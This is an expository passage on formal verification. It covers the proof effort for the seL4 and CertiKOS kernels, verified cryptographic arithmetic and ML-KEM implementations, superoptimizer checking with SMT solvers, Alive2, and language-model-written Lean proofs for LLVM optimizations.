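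### Size, effort and mistakes found

Klein and colleagues give these sizes for the 2009 kernel:

| Layer | Lines of source | Lines in Isabelle/HOL | Invariants | Lines of proof linking it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | – | 4,900 | about 75 | – |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | about 80 | 110,000 |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 0 | 55,000 |

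The design, Haskell prototype and C code of seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The proofs took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into proofs specific to seL4. Linking the abstract and executable specifications took about 8 of those 11 person-years, and 80% of that work went into invariants. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a similar new kernel with 6 person-years of proof work.

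Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every operation of the kernel must preserve each of them. If the kernel keeps a linked list, the prover has to show that no pointer update anywhere in the kernel damages it. Cock and colleagues suspected that the total effort grows with the square of the kernel's size.

Proving the link between the two specifications led to some 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these concerned bugs. Cock and colleagues had found many more slips in the abstract specification, which cannot be run. In the C code, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had turned up 16 defects before the main proof work began, and the proof found another 144. This comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage, because the team had not tested the C code intensively. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm,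 but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller used the value 255 to signal "no interrupt", but one line of code tested for 0.

### What "compact" means for a kernel

The abstract specification is about 5,000 lines long, while the state machine for IronFleet's key-value store takes 34. The specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in Isabelle/HOL, but more than half as long as the original C source.

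Much of the specification's length comes from the interface. The specification has to state how each request encodes its arguments and which error each bad argument produces, and Cock and colleagues note that this part looks much the same in the abstract and executable specifications. During the C proof, the team also changed the specifications 34 times to include limits of the code, such as the largest allowed identifier for an address space. A specification can avoid such details only by leaving the behaviour open, as seL4's does with scheduling, and this weakens its guarantees.

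A kernel's abstract specification helps mainly by reducing what a reader has to keep in mind, and less by being shorter. Someone who wants to know what moving a capability does can read that it renames a location in a tree, without learning how the list is linked or which checks the programmer left out. Those who care about one property can add a still more abstract layer that covers only that property. Klein and colleagues did this for security, including the integrity and information-flow theorems covered in later sections. They estimate that proving these theorems on the abstract specification instead of the code cut the effort at least tenfold.

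### CertiKOS and thin layers

CertiKOS, a family of kernels that Ronghui Gu, Zhong Shao and colleagues built at Yale University and verified in the proof checker Coq, divides the work differently. One version, published in 2015, has 37 layers. Each layer offers a set of operations with specifications, and a small module of code uses them to implement the operations of the next layer up. The theorem for each module M, between a lower layer L₁ and an upper layer L₂, is a *contextual refinement*: for every client program P,

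behaviours(P with M, on L₁) ⊆ behaviours(P, on L₂).

Suppose L₁ offers raw memory and M implements a queue as a linked list. L₂ offers the queue as a plain sequence, with operations to add and remove items, and hides the memory that holds the pointers. Code above L₂ cannot damage the list, so only M's few functions have to preserve its invariant. seL4's theorem also covers every client program, but only at the kernel's outer boundary. Inside the kernel, all the code has to preserve each invariant.

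Layers also help with concurrency. Each proof covers one processor at a time and treats the others as an environment that may act at certain points, within stated rules. A low layer implements a lock, and higher layers can treat all the work done on the protected data while the lock is held as a single step. In 2016 the group published a verified kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembly that runs on several processors at once, while the seL4 proof assumes a single processor. The drawback of layering is that programmers must arrange the kernel as a stack in which modules use only what lies below them, whereas seL4's parts depend heavily on one another.

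### Coverage today and the cost of change

The seL4 project states on its website that its ARM and 64-bit RISC-V versions have proofs from the abstract specification down to the binary at moderate optimization levels. Proofs for more aggressive optimization are still under development. By 2025 the project also had proofs down to the C code, but not the binary, for 64-bit x86 and 64-bit Arm processors. Each proof applies to a particular configuration, so a user who enables an option outside it loses the guarantee.

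The proofs have to change with the kernel. By 2014, Klein and colleagues were maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, against 200,000 in 2009. The cost of a change depends less on its size than on how many invariants it disturbs, as three examples from the original project show:

- Adding a system call that performs a short sequence of existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week of one person's time to verify.
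- Adding interrupts, address spaces and ARM's page tables took several person-months to design and write, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- Adding single-use capabilities for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that.

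## How is fast cryptographic code proved to match a textbook formula?

seL4's specification runs to thousands of lines because a kernel has a wide interface. A cryptographic algorithm has a narrow one: bytes go in, bytes come out, and a public standard defines the relation between them in formulas and short pieces of pseudocode. For example, X25519, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, spends most of its time multiplying numbers modulo the prime 2^255 − 19. The specification of that step is one line:

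```python
def mul(x, y):
    return x * y % (2**255 - 19)
```

Fast code for the same step is long and hard to review because processors work on 64-bit numbers and programmers tune the code to each processor. Polubelova (2021), in *Building a Formally Verified High-Performance Multi-Platform Cryptographic Library in F∗*, notes that libraries such as OpenSSL contain dozens of versions of each algorithm, in a mix of C and assembly. A mistake may affect only inputs that almost never occur. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, described a bug in a rarely executed part of an X25519 implementation. The error rate was very low, but customers still noticed it at 50 million requests a second.

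### Multiplying in pieces

Suppose we want 100 × 200 modulo 1021, which is 2^10 − 3, on a processor that handles only small numbers. We can split each number into 5-bit pieces, called *limbs*:

- 100 = 4 + 3 × 32
- 200 = 8 + 6 × 32

Long multiplication gives 4 × 8 = 32 ones, 4 × 6 + 3 × 8 = 48 thirty-twos, and 3 × 6 = 18 1024s. Since 1024 is equivalent to 3 modulo 1021, the 18 1024s are equivalent to 54 ones. Adding these to the 32 ones gives 86 ones and 48 thirty-twos.

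These are too big for 5-bit limbs, so the program carries. It splits 86 into 22 + 2 × 32 and moves the 2 up, which leaves 22 and 50. It then splits 50 into 18 + 32. The extra 32 thirty-twos make 1024, which leaves remainder 3 modulo 1021, so the program adds 3 to the 22. The limbs are now 25 and 18, and the program has found the remainder of 20,000 modulo 1021, 25 + 18 × 32 = 601, without dividing.

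The same scheme works for 2^255 − 19 with five limbs of 51 bits and a folding factor of 19:

```python
def value(a):
    return sum(a[i] * 2**(51 * i) for i in range(5))

def columns(a, b):
    c = [0] * 5
    for i in range(5):
        for j in range(5):
            if i + j < 5:
                c[i + j] += a[i] * b[j]
            else:
                c[i + j - 5] += 19 * a[i] * b[j]
    return c
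```

Real code writes out all 25 products and then carries. `value` is the abstraction function. The prover must show that the value of the result equals `value(a) * value(b)` modulo p, and that no limb or column overflows its register.

For the first duty, *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, proves the folding rule once for every modulus of the form s − c. Because a + s·b = (a + c·b) + b·(s − c), the numbers a + s·b and a + c·b leave the same remainder when divided by s − c. In the small example, s is 1024 and c is 3.

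Tests can mislead about the second duty. Suppose that the small processor has 12-bit registers, which hold numbers up to 4,095. If all four limbs are 31, the columns are 3,844 and 1,922, which fit. The carries described above then leave 193 and 26. These limbs still represent the correct value, but 193 is far too big for a 5-bit limb, and if the program squares the result next, 193² = 37,249 overflows. Testing with the inputs 100 and 200 does not reveal this problem. With 51-bit limbs, the largest column is below 77 × 2^102, which fits easily in the 128 bits of two registers, but the prover still has to show that the carries keep the limbs small enough for the operations that follow.

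### Proving handwritten code correct

The most direct method is to write the fast code by hand and prove it against the formula. AWS's *s2n-bignum* is a library of assembly routines for large numbers, and each has a proof in HOL Light, a proof checker with a very small core. The theorem for multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 on Arm processors has three parts:

- *Before*: the machine code is in memory, the registers point to two inputs of four 64-bit words each, with values m and n, and the output area does not overlap the code.
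- *After*: control has returned to the caller, and the output area holds (m × n) mod p.
- *In between*: the routine changes only the output area, the processor's flags and registers that the calling convention lets it use.

This statement leaves out the limbs, the carries and the order of instructions, so AWS can write a different routine for each processor and prove the same conclusion for all of them. According to Amazon Science's *Better-performing “25519” elliptic-curve cryptography*, recent Intel chips have instructions that run two chains of carries in parallel, while multiplication on Amazon's Graviton 2 is slow enough that replacing some multiplications with additions saves time. The new routines increased the speed of X25519 by an average of 113% across three processors.

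The proof is about the bytes in the compiled file, so it doesn't depend on a compiler or assembler being correct. It assumes that the mathematical model of the processor is correct, and Amazon's engineers test that model by running random instructions on real chips and comparing the results with the model's.

HACL\* and EverCrypt grew out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University (*Project Everest*, 2025). Their programmers write in a higher-level language called Low\*, a C-like part of F\*, whose verifier relies on an SMT solver. They prove that the code uses memory safely and matches a mathematical specification, and a tool called KaRaMeL then translates it into C. Some algorithms also have verified Intel assembly versions, written in a language called Vale. EverCrypt provides a single interface to these versions and chooses one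 to suit the processor.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan, one of HACL\*'s authors, counts 245,000 lines of F\* for 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The trusted base includes F\*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and 1,800 lines of handwritten C. A later section covers the bugs that users have found in HACL\*.

Cryptol and SAW suit code that already exists. Cryptol is a language for writing cryptographic algorithms as short executable programs. SAW, the Software Analysis Workbench, runs the C or assembly code on symbols instead of numbers to express each output bit as a formula over the input bits. It does the same with the Cryptol program, and a solver compares the two formulas, as in translation validation. Code that shuffles bits needs little manual proof this way, but SAW has to unroll loops, so it usually covers only fixed input lengths.

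Solvers are also bad at handling products of large numbers, so AWS combines tools. AWS (2024) explained that, for the elliptic curve P-384, SAW assumes the multiplication routines are correct because s2n-bignum and Fiat-Crypto (described below) supply those proofs. SAW then shows that the remaining code matches a Cryptol program. Another tool translates that program into Coq, where a proof connects it to the textbook mathematical definition. The Cryptol program is therefore an intermediate layer between the code and that definition.

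### Generating the code from the formula

Erbsen and colleagues argue that proofs of handwritten code repeat the same work. An earlier project needed 27 times as many annotations for multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 as for 2^127 − 1, although the algorithm and the reason it works are the same. Their system, Fiat-Crypto, generates the fast code from one general program in Coq.

The general program represents a number as a list of pairs, each a weight and a value, so 100 is `[(1, 4), (32, 3)]`. If c is a single number, multiplication and folding are, in Python:

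```python
def mul(p, q):
    return [(w * v, x * y) for w, x in p for v, y in q]

def reduce(p, s, c):
    low = [(w, x) for w, x in p if w % s != 0]
    high = [(w // s, c * x) for w, x in p if w % s == 0]
    return low + high
```

For 100 and 200, `mul` returns `[(1, 32), (32, 24), (32, 24), (1024, 18)]`, and `reduce` turns the last pair into `(1, 54)`. Adding the values that share a weight gives 86 for weight 1 and 48 for weight 32, as before. The correctness proofs take a few lines each because they don't depend on the number or size of the limbs.

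This program would be hopelessly slow if it handled lists at run time. However, the weights are known in advance, and only the values depend on the input. Coq therefore carries out every step that involves weights alone, a technique called *partial evaluation*. For two 5-bit limbs, all that remains is

```python
r0 = x0*y0 + 3*x1*y1
r1 = x0*y1 + x1*y0
```

A compiler that Erbsen and colleagues proved correct in Coq then works out the range of every variable and assigns it a register size. If every input limb is at most 31, `r0` is at most 3,844 and fits in a 16-bit variable. This deals with the second duty without any annotations, but ranges alone are too crude for some tricks. The expression (a + b)(c + d) − ac can never be negative, but a tool that looks only at ranges does not track that ac is part of the product. The programmer can supply the expression ad + bc + bd, which Coq proves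 equal to the original, and the compiler uses it to find the range.

The output is C, so the C compiler remains in the trusted base. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their code for P-256, the curve web servers use most, it produced wrong results because GCC had miscompiled it. *CryptOpt*, which the next section covers, replaces the C compiler with a search for fast assembly and a proved checker.

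Generated code can be as fast as handwritten code. Erbsen and colleagues measured these times for one X25519 multiplication on an Intel Broadwell processor:

| Implementation | Language | Processor cycles |
|---|---|---|
| amd64-64 | Assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat-Crypto, with an extra optimization | C | 152,195 |
| sandy2x | Assembly | 154,313 |
| HACL\* | C | 154,982 |
| donna64 | C | 168,502 |
| Fiat-Crypto | C | 174,637 |

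The extra optimization computes (19 × a) × b instead of 19 × (a × b), because 19 × a still fits in 64 bits and a × b does not. Erbsen and colleagues warn that the differences among the five fastest implementations are too small to matter. For P-256, where compilers handle carries badly, the best assembly was about twice as fast as their C code.

### Compiling a low-level language with a proved compiler

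Jasmin combines assembly-level control with loops and procedures. The programmer picks the instructions and decides which values stay in registers, and a compiler proved correct in Coq turns the program into assembly. A proof about the Jasmin program therefore also applies to the assembly, with no need to trust a C compiler.

The proofs about the program itself are done in EasyCrypt, a proof checker designed for cryptography. EasyCrypt can also reason about attackers and probabilities, so the chain of proofs can extend beyond the formula to the algorithm's security. In *Formally verifying Kyber* (2024), Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues use EasyCrypt to prove that the algorithm in ML-KEM, a standard discussed below, meets its security definition, and they connect this proof to optimized implementations. The proof treats the hash functions as ideal random functions, a common assumption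 in cryptography. The proofs in Fiat-Crypto and s2n-bignum cover only the arithmetic and leave the algorithm's security to cryptographers.

The drawback of Jasmin's control is that each program targets one kind of processor, so supporting another means writing and proving another program.

### The number-theoretic transform in ML-KEM

ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on a key that cryptographers believe quantum computers cannot break. The US standards institute NIST published it in 2024 as the standard FIPS 203. Its main operation multiplies polynomials that have 256 coefficients modulo 3,329, with the rule that x^256 = −1. The schoolbook method is short:

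```python
def schoolbook(f, g):
    h = [0] * 256
    for i in range(256):
        for j in range(256):
            sign = 1 if i + j < 256 else -1
            h[(i + j) % 256] += sign * f[i] * g[j]
    return [c % 3329 for c in h]
```

It needs 65,536 multiplications. The *number-theoretic transform* (NTT) cuts this to about 3,600 by converting both polynomials into a form in which multiplication is cheap, and converting the product back. A tiny version shows why it works. Take polynomials with two coefficients modulo 13, where x² = −1. The schoolbook product of 1 + 2x and 3 + 4x is 3 + 10x + 8x², which becomes 8 + 10x. Modulo 13, the numbers 5 and 8 also have the square −1, so we can evaluate the polynomials at those two points instead:

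| | at 5 | at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2x | 11 | 4 |
| 3 + 4x | 10 | 9 |
| Product modulo 13 | 6 | 10 |

The only polynomial with two coefficients that has the values 6 and 10 at these points is 8 + 10x. The transform needs two multiplications for the product itself instead of four, and the saving grows with the length. FIPS 203 computes the full-size transform in seven rounds:

```python
def ntt(f):
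    f, i, length = list(f), 1, 128
    while length >= 2:
        for start in range(0, 256, 2 * length):
            zeta = pow(17, bitrev7(i), 3329)
            i += 1
            for j in range(start, start + length):
                t = zeta * f[j + length] % 3329
                f[j + length] = (f[j] - t) % 3329
                f[j] = (f[j] + t) % 3329
        length //= 2
    return f
```

Here `bitrev7` reverses the order of a number's seven bits. The result is 128 pairs of coefficients, which the program multiplies pair by pair.

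It is easy to see that `schoolbook` multiplies polynomials but hard to see that `ntt` does, and the standard defines ML-KEM in terms of the transform. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. They copied the standard's pseudocode almost line by line into Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved that this transform preserves addition and multiplication and loses no information. Multiplying through the transform therefore gives the schoolbook product. They also proved that the fast Rust code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, computes the same transform as the Lean version.

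For the second proof, a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions that don't use pointers or memory. This is possible because Rust's compiler guarantees that no two parts of a program can change the same data at once. The engineers can keep writing ordinary Rust, but this approach adds Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and models of the processor's special instructions to the trusted base. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and Lean checked them.

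One function from ML-KEM, simplified by Ho and colleagues, shows what such a proof has to catch. To find x modulo 3,329 without dividing, for x below 6,658, the code computes

x − ((x × 1,290,168) >> 32) × 3,329.

The constant is 2^32 / 3,329 rounded up, and `>> 32` divides by 2^32 and drops the fraction. If a programmer rounded down to 1,290,167, the function would return 3,329 instead of 0 for the input 3,329, and would be correct for the other 6,657 inputs.

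The proofs found mistakes in such edge cases. An assertion in the transform required a coefficient to be less than 3,329 when it could equal 3,329, a mistake that an outside audit also found. In SHA-3, a hash function that ML-KEM uses, a routine that produces output in several calls could overwrite bytes it had just written. In a Rust implementation of FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM, a function that compares two arrays had the specification `255 if a == b else 0`. The code shifted by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned a number other than 0 for some unequal arrays, and the program's output could then depend on a secret. The code looks very different from its specification because it must avoid branches, which could reveal through timing where the arrays differ.

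ML-KEM also draws random-looking coefficients from SHA-3's output and discards those that are 3,329 or more, with no fixed limit on the number of attempts. A proof cannot simply equate this program with a function unless the loop is known to end. Ho and colleagues formalized an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe that it does. The function that scrambles SHA-3's internal state is reversible, so repeating it eventually brings back the starting state. That state contains 43 groups of three zero bytes, and each group yields acceptable coefficients. The loop must therefore end, although the bound on the number of attempts is astronomically large.

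Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* describes how Amazon's implementation, mlkem-native, postpones reducing modulo 3,329 for as long as the numbers fit in 16 bits, which makes overflow the main danger. A tool called CBMC checks that no number or array in the C code goes out of bounds, but not that the answers are right. HOL Light proves that the transform and other critical routines, which are written in assembly, compute the right result. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 191 CBMC proofs and 36 HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM. The transform needed 300 to 400 lines of proof for 500 lines of code, while the code that discards large coefficients needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code.

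### Running the specification

The Cryptol programs and the Lean specifications can both be run, so people can test them. Standards bodies publish *test vectors*, which are inputs with their correct outputs, and Ho and colleagues run their Lean specifications on these to catch copying errors. A few vectors can expose a wrong constant or loop bound in a cryptographic formula, because such an error usually changes almost every output. A missed carry in fast code may change only one output in billions, but the specification has no carries to miss because it uses whole numbers of any size.

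Test vectors provide little evidence about branches they never reach, such as the handling of an invalid message, and none about whether the standard itself is sound. Ho and colleagues address part of this by proving properties stated in the standard, for example that its tables of constants are correct and that decryption fails no more often than specified.

### Size, speed and deployment

For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues report these numbers of lines:

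| | Text of the standard | Specification in Lean | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| ML-DSA (signatures) | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| All components | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

The specification is about a sixth as long as the code. The proof has 7.5 lines per line of code, close to IronFleet's figure, but this count excludes another 51,688 lines that state lemmas and intermediate definitions.

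Verified code is no longer generally slow. On an Intel Xeon processor, SymCrypt's verified Rust ran ML-KEM's main operations 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the library's older, unverified C. Verified assembly from Formosa, a project that uses Jasmin, was the fastest verified version, at two to three times the speed of the C. On Amazon's servers, mlkem-native was 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast as the reference C code that it replaced. But SymCrypt's verified Rust version of the hash function SHA-2 was about 40% slower than its C version, and HACL\*'s FrodoKEM took about 12 times as long as the reference code.

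Many people now run such code without knowing it:

| Project | Proof tools | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | F\* | Firefox, Linux, WireGuard, Python |
| Fiat-Crypto | Coq | Google's BoringSSL library, and through it Chrome and Android |
| s2n-bignum, mlkem-native | HOL Light, CBMC | AWS-LC, the library behind many Amazon services |
| Formosa | EasyCrypt, Coq | Signal, PQShield |
| libcrux | F\* | Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH |
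| SymCrypt | Lean | Test versions of Windows |
| Apple corecrypto | SAW, Isabelle | Apple devices |

Most of these entries come from Ho and colleagues. The Windows entry, which covers ML-KEM and SHA-3, comes from Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (July 2026). Apple released its proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in May 2026, and Reinhardt's *Apple shipped formal proofs for its post-quantum crypto* gives the company's figure of 2.5 billion active devices. Apple proved its portable C code against the standard and then proved its Arm assembly equivalent to that C, so the C serves as a reference implementation. SAW could not cover messages of arbitrary length in ML-DSA, so Apple tested those instead.

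A library listed in this table may contain code that has no proof. AWS says it has verified only some of the algorithms in its library, and only for certain processors. Ho and colleagues describe their versions of SHA-2, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM as experimental, and Microsoft does not distribute them with SymCrypt.

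## How is code found by automated search checked against a naive program?

A *superoptimizer* is a program that searches for the fastest instruction sequence with the same behaviour as a given one. Unlike the cryptographic code in the last section, which people or tools proved correct had derived from the formula, its output comes with no derivation. Even a four-instruction result can baffle an expert, so trust in it has to rest on a check against a plainer program that does the same job.

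### The average of two bytes

The obvious way to average two numbers, rounding down, is (x + y) / 2. With 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, this gives 22 for 200 and 100, because the sum of 300 wraps round to 44. A well-known trick avoids the overflow:

```python
def fast(x, y):
    return (x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1)
```

The AND operation, `x & y`, keeps the bits that both numbers have, and the XOR operation, `x ^ y`, keeps the bits that only one has. For 200 and 100 the results are 64 and 172. Shifting 172 right by one bit halves it to 86, and 64 + 86 = 150. This works because x + y = 2(x & y) + (x ^ y), and halving each term on the right never requires a number above 255.

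To check it for every input, we can ask Z3, an SMT solver, for an input on which the trick is wrong:

```python
from z3 import *
x, y = BitVecs("x y", 8)
wide = ZeroExt(8, x) + ZeroExt(8, y)
reference = Extract(7, 0, LShR(wide, 1))
fast = (x & y) + LShR(x ^ y, 1)
s = Solver()
s.add(reference != fast)
print(s.check())
```

`ZeroExt` adds eight zero bits to each number, so the sum has 16 bits and cannot wrap. `LShR` shifts right, and `Extract` keeps the lowest eight bits. The program prints `unsat`, which means no values of x and y make the two results differ. Z3 turns each result bit into a logical formula over the 16 input bits. When the values of a few input bits already lead to a contradiction, it rules out every pair with those values. A loop could also test all 65,536 pairs of bytes, but there are too many pairs of 32-bit numbers to test this way. The query can check those with only its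 widths changed.

The reference has to use wider arithmetic than the code it specifies. Without the two `ZeroExt` calls, the solver would report a pair such as 200 and 100 as a counterexample, although the trick gives the correct result for that pair and the reference doesn't. Searching for code that matches the narrow reference would be worse, because the search would find a fast program that returns 22 for that pair, and the proof would succeed.

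### Search, quick test, full check

Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that tried every combination of a processor's instructions, first of length one, then of length two, and so on, until one matched a given function. One of its finds computes the sign of a number x (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions. A compiler needed nine, and clever programmers managed with six. The four instructions use a second register, d, and the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor records overflow:

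| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x, which moves its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract d and the carry from d | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 0 |
| Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry if x was not 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Double d and add the carry | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 |

Massalin's first version compared complete Boolean formulas for the two programs. It could check only 40 candidates a second and find programs of up to three instructions. Running each candidate on a few chosen inputs first raised the rate to 50,000 a second and made it possible to find programs of 12 instructions in several hours. For the sign function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. Because the formulas for most interesting functions did not fit in memory, Massalin dropped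 the formula comparison and inspected the programs that passed the tests by hand. He had not yet found a wrong one, but such tests can still miss mistakes. For example, a program that used only the lowest 16 bits of x would pass all of them but treat 40,000 as negative.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken replaced exhaustive search with random search in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013). Their tool, STOKE, makes random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one. It scores each version on how far its outputs are from the correct ones and how fast it should run, and sometimes keeps a worse version to avoid getting stuck. Unlike Massalin's search, STOKE isn't guaranteed to find the shortest program, but it can handle longer programs. A solver then checks the versions that remain.

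Solvers also make the quick tests better, because each failed check supplies a new test. Suppose that a search for the average of two bytes starts with a single test, 4 and 6:

| Candidate | 4 and 6 (should be 5) | 200 and 100 (should be 150) | 1 and 1 (should be 1) | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(x + y) >> 1` | 5 | | | Wrong for 200 and 100 |
| `(x >> 1) + (y >> 1)` | 5 | 150 | | Wrong for 1 and 1 |
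| `(x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1)` | 5 | 150 | 1 | No counterexample |

Each row adds a test, and the search runs the solver only on the few candidates that pass every test so far. Programmers call this *counterexample-guided* search. The solver's last answer proves that the final candidate matches the naive program.

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) applies a version of this loop to LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, Rust and Swift. LLVM optimizes programs in an intermediate language. Souper takes fragments in that language and uses the solver to connect a set of instructions so that the result agrees with the fragment on one input, then to check whether the two agree on all inputs. It first looks for a replacement with no new instructions, then one with a single instruction, and so on. *PrediPrune* (2025) describes a more recent workflow in which Souper lists between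 a few and several hundred candidate replacements for each fragment and passes them to the solver.

Souper also uses conditions that the program has already tested. Suppose a fragment checks whether a equals x and differs from y. If the program reaches this point only when x is less than y, the second comparison is redundant, and Souper can remove it. While compiling LLVM itself, Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting compiler was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, and Sasnauskas and colleagues did not yet know why it was slower. Developers of LLVM and of Microsoft's C++ compiler have added some of Souper's suggestions by hand.

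### Where the solver gives up

Wikipedia lists five programs that count the 1 bits in a number. According to Sasnauskas and colleagues, Souper can prove the first three equivalent. The fourth contains a loop, which Souper would have to unroll completely, and the fifth reads partial answers from a table in memory, which Souper does not model.

A solver works on a formula of fixed size. A loop that may run any number of times has no such formula, so a tool either unrolls it up to some limit or needs an invariant. Memory is difficult because a pointer may point almost anywhere. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model* that, without more information, the checker has to assume that each operation may read or write any live object. With ten objects and five such operations, that makes 100,000 combinations. Floating-point operations turn into large formulas, and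 reordering them usually changes the rounded result, so many useful rewrites are not equal to the original.

Solvers can also fail on integer arithmetic. Dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again can never give more than x. The algebra makes this obvious to a person, but it is lost when a solver breaks the operations into single bits. In an experiment in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a solver-based checker failed to confirm this inequality for 32-bit numbers in two hours.

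### Why a compiler needs refinement

That checker was Alive2, a translation validator for LLVM. If an optimized function does not refine the original, Alive2 tries to produce an input that demonstrates the failure. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that they test for refinement because compilers often change the meaning of code, but only in allowed ways.

For example, a C compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with "true" when x is a signed integer. On most processors, adding 1 to the largest possible x would wrap round to a negative number, and the comparison would be false. But the C standard leaves signed overflow *undefined*, so the program may do anything in that case, including returning "true". A check that the two versions always give equal results would reject this valid replacement.

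LLVM has two main kinds of undefined behaviour. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, permits the whole program to do anything from then on. A milder kind produces a *poison value*, which stands for a result that nobody should use. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, and the program's behaviour becomes undefined only if it uses the value for something that needs a definite answer, such as choosing a branch. This lets a compiler move an addition that might overflow out of a loop, where it may run unnecessarily, without making the program undefined. Liao and colleagues spell out refinement for a single input as follows:

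- If the original triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the optimized version may do anything.
- If the original returns poison, the optimized version may return any value or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the original returns a definite value, the optimized version must return the same value.

Poison causes mistakes that are easy to overlook. For example, a loop that starts from 0 and adds x to it n times can't be replaced with x × n, because when n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 without using x, while the multiplication returns poison.

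The first rule also affects anyone who uses a short C program as a specification. If the reference for averaging two signed 32-bit integers is `(x + y) / 2`, its behaviour is undefined whenever the sum overflows. The fast version may then return anything for those inputs and still pass, whereas the narrow reference for unsigned bytes required a wrong answer.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered it impractical to prove LLVM's roughly 2.6 million lines of C++ correct, so their tool, Alive2, checks individual results. It unrolls loops only up to a limit and caps time and memory. They designed it to avoid false alarms, even though this means it misses some bugs. When they ran it on LLVM's own tests, they found 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by the time of the paper.

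Some of these bugs came from the specification itself. LLVM's manual describes the intermediate language in English, and it was vague about what happens when an instruction that picks one of two values receives a poison value. Lopes and colleagues count at least five possible readings and found several of them in use in different parts of the compiler. The conflicting readings together produced wrong programs. The developers had to agree on one reading before anyone could tell which part was at fault. The work led to eight corrections to the manual.

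### Language models that write the proofs

Proof checkers such as Lean can handle loops and products because a person can supply the invariant or the algebra, but writing such proofs by hand for every optimization would take far too long. Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to write them. For each pair of functions, ordinary code first writes the refinement theorem in Lean and a partial proof, which has one case for each way something could be undefined and settles the routine cases. The model must then fill the remaining gaps by showing that the two results are equal and that the optimized version introduces no new undefined behaviour.

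At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample. It only has to propose concrete inputs, and Trivet turns them into a proof that refinement fails. Lean checks both kinds of proof, and Trivet also rejects any refinement proof that alters the theorem, leaves a gap or adds an assumption. The trusted base therefore excludes the model but includes Lean and the formal semantics of LLVM's instructions.

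One test case replaces a loop with a division. The original program divides n by a, rounding down, and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result x. With n = 100, a = 5 and b = 3, x starts at 20 and the count reaches 6, which equals ⌊100 / 15⌋. The invariant is that the count so far plus ⌊x / b⌋ equals ⌊n / (ab)⌋. Each pass adds 1 to the count and takes 1 from ⌊x / b⌋, so the sum stays the same. With this invariant, Lean checks the loop for any number of passes, whereas Alive2 would check only the first few.

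Of 148 LLVM optimizations, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. For the remaining one, the model never found the counterexample, in which n = 0 and x is poisoned. Half of the 148 theorems cover every bit width at once, which Alive2 cannot express. Proofs of the 60 valid cases without loops took 11 minutes on average. The partial proofs cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47 on the 47 of these cases that the model could also prove without them.

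In a comparison, Trivet and Alive2 complemented each other. On 15 easy cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet took eight minutes on average. On 15 harder ones, Alive2 proved 5 within two hours, while Trivet proved all 15 within 21 minutes. Liao and colleagues chose the hard cases because Alive2 had not finished them in ten seconds, so the experiment does not measure how often Alive2 fails in ordinary use. Trivet does not yet handle memory or floating-point numbers, and it accepts only simple loops that the optimization removes entirely.

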